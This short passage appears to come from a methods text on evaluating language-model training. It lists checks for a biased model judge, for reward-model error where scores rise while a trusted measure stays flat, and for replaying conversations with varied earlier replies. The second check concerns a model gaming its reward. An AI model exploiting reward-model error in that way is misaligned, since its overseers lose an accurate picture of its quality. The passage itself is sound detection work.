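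- To detect a biased judge, repeat the evaluation with a judge from a model family that neither wrote nor labelled the training data. Then rewrite the responses in a neutral style and see whether the ranking changes.
- To detect reward-model error, compare its scores with an answer key or human ratings on fresh responses from several points in training. A score that rises while the trusted measure stays flat or falls is a warning sign.
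- For conversations, replay the same user messages with earlier replies from the trained model, from a source model and from a neutral placeholder. Repeating this with copies trained on different preference data would show whether the source of the pairs makes a model more vulnerable to its own mistakes. For long single responses, the test that cuts responses at several positions serves the same purpose.
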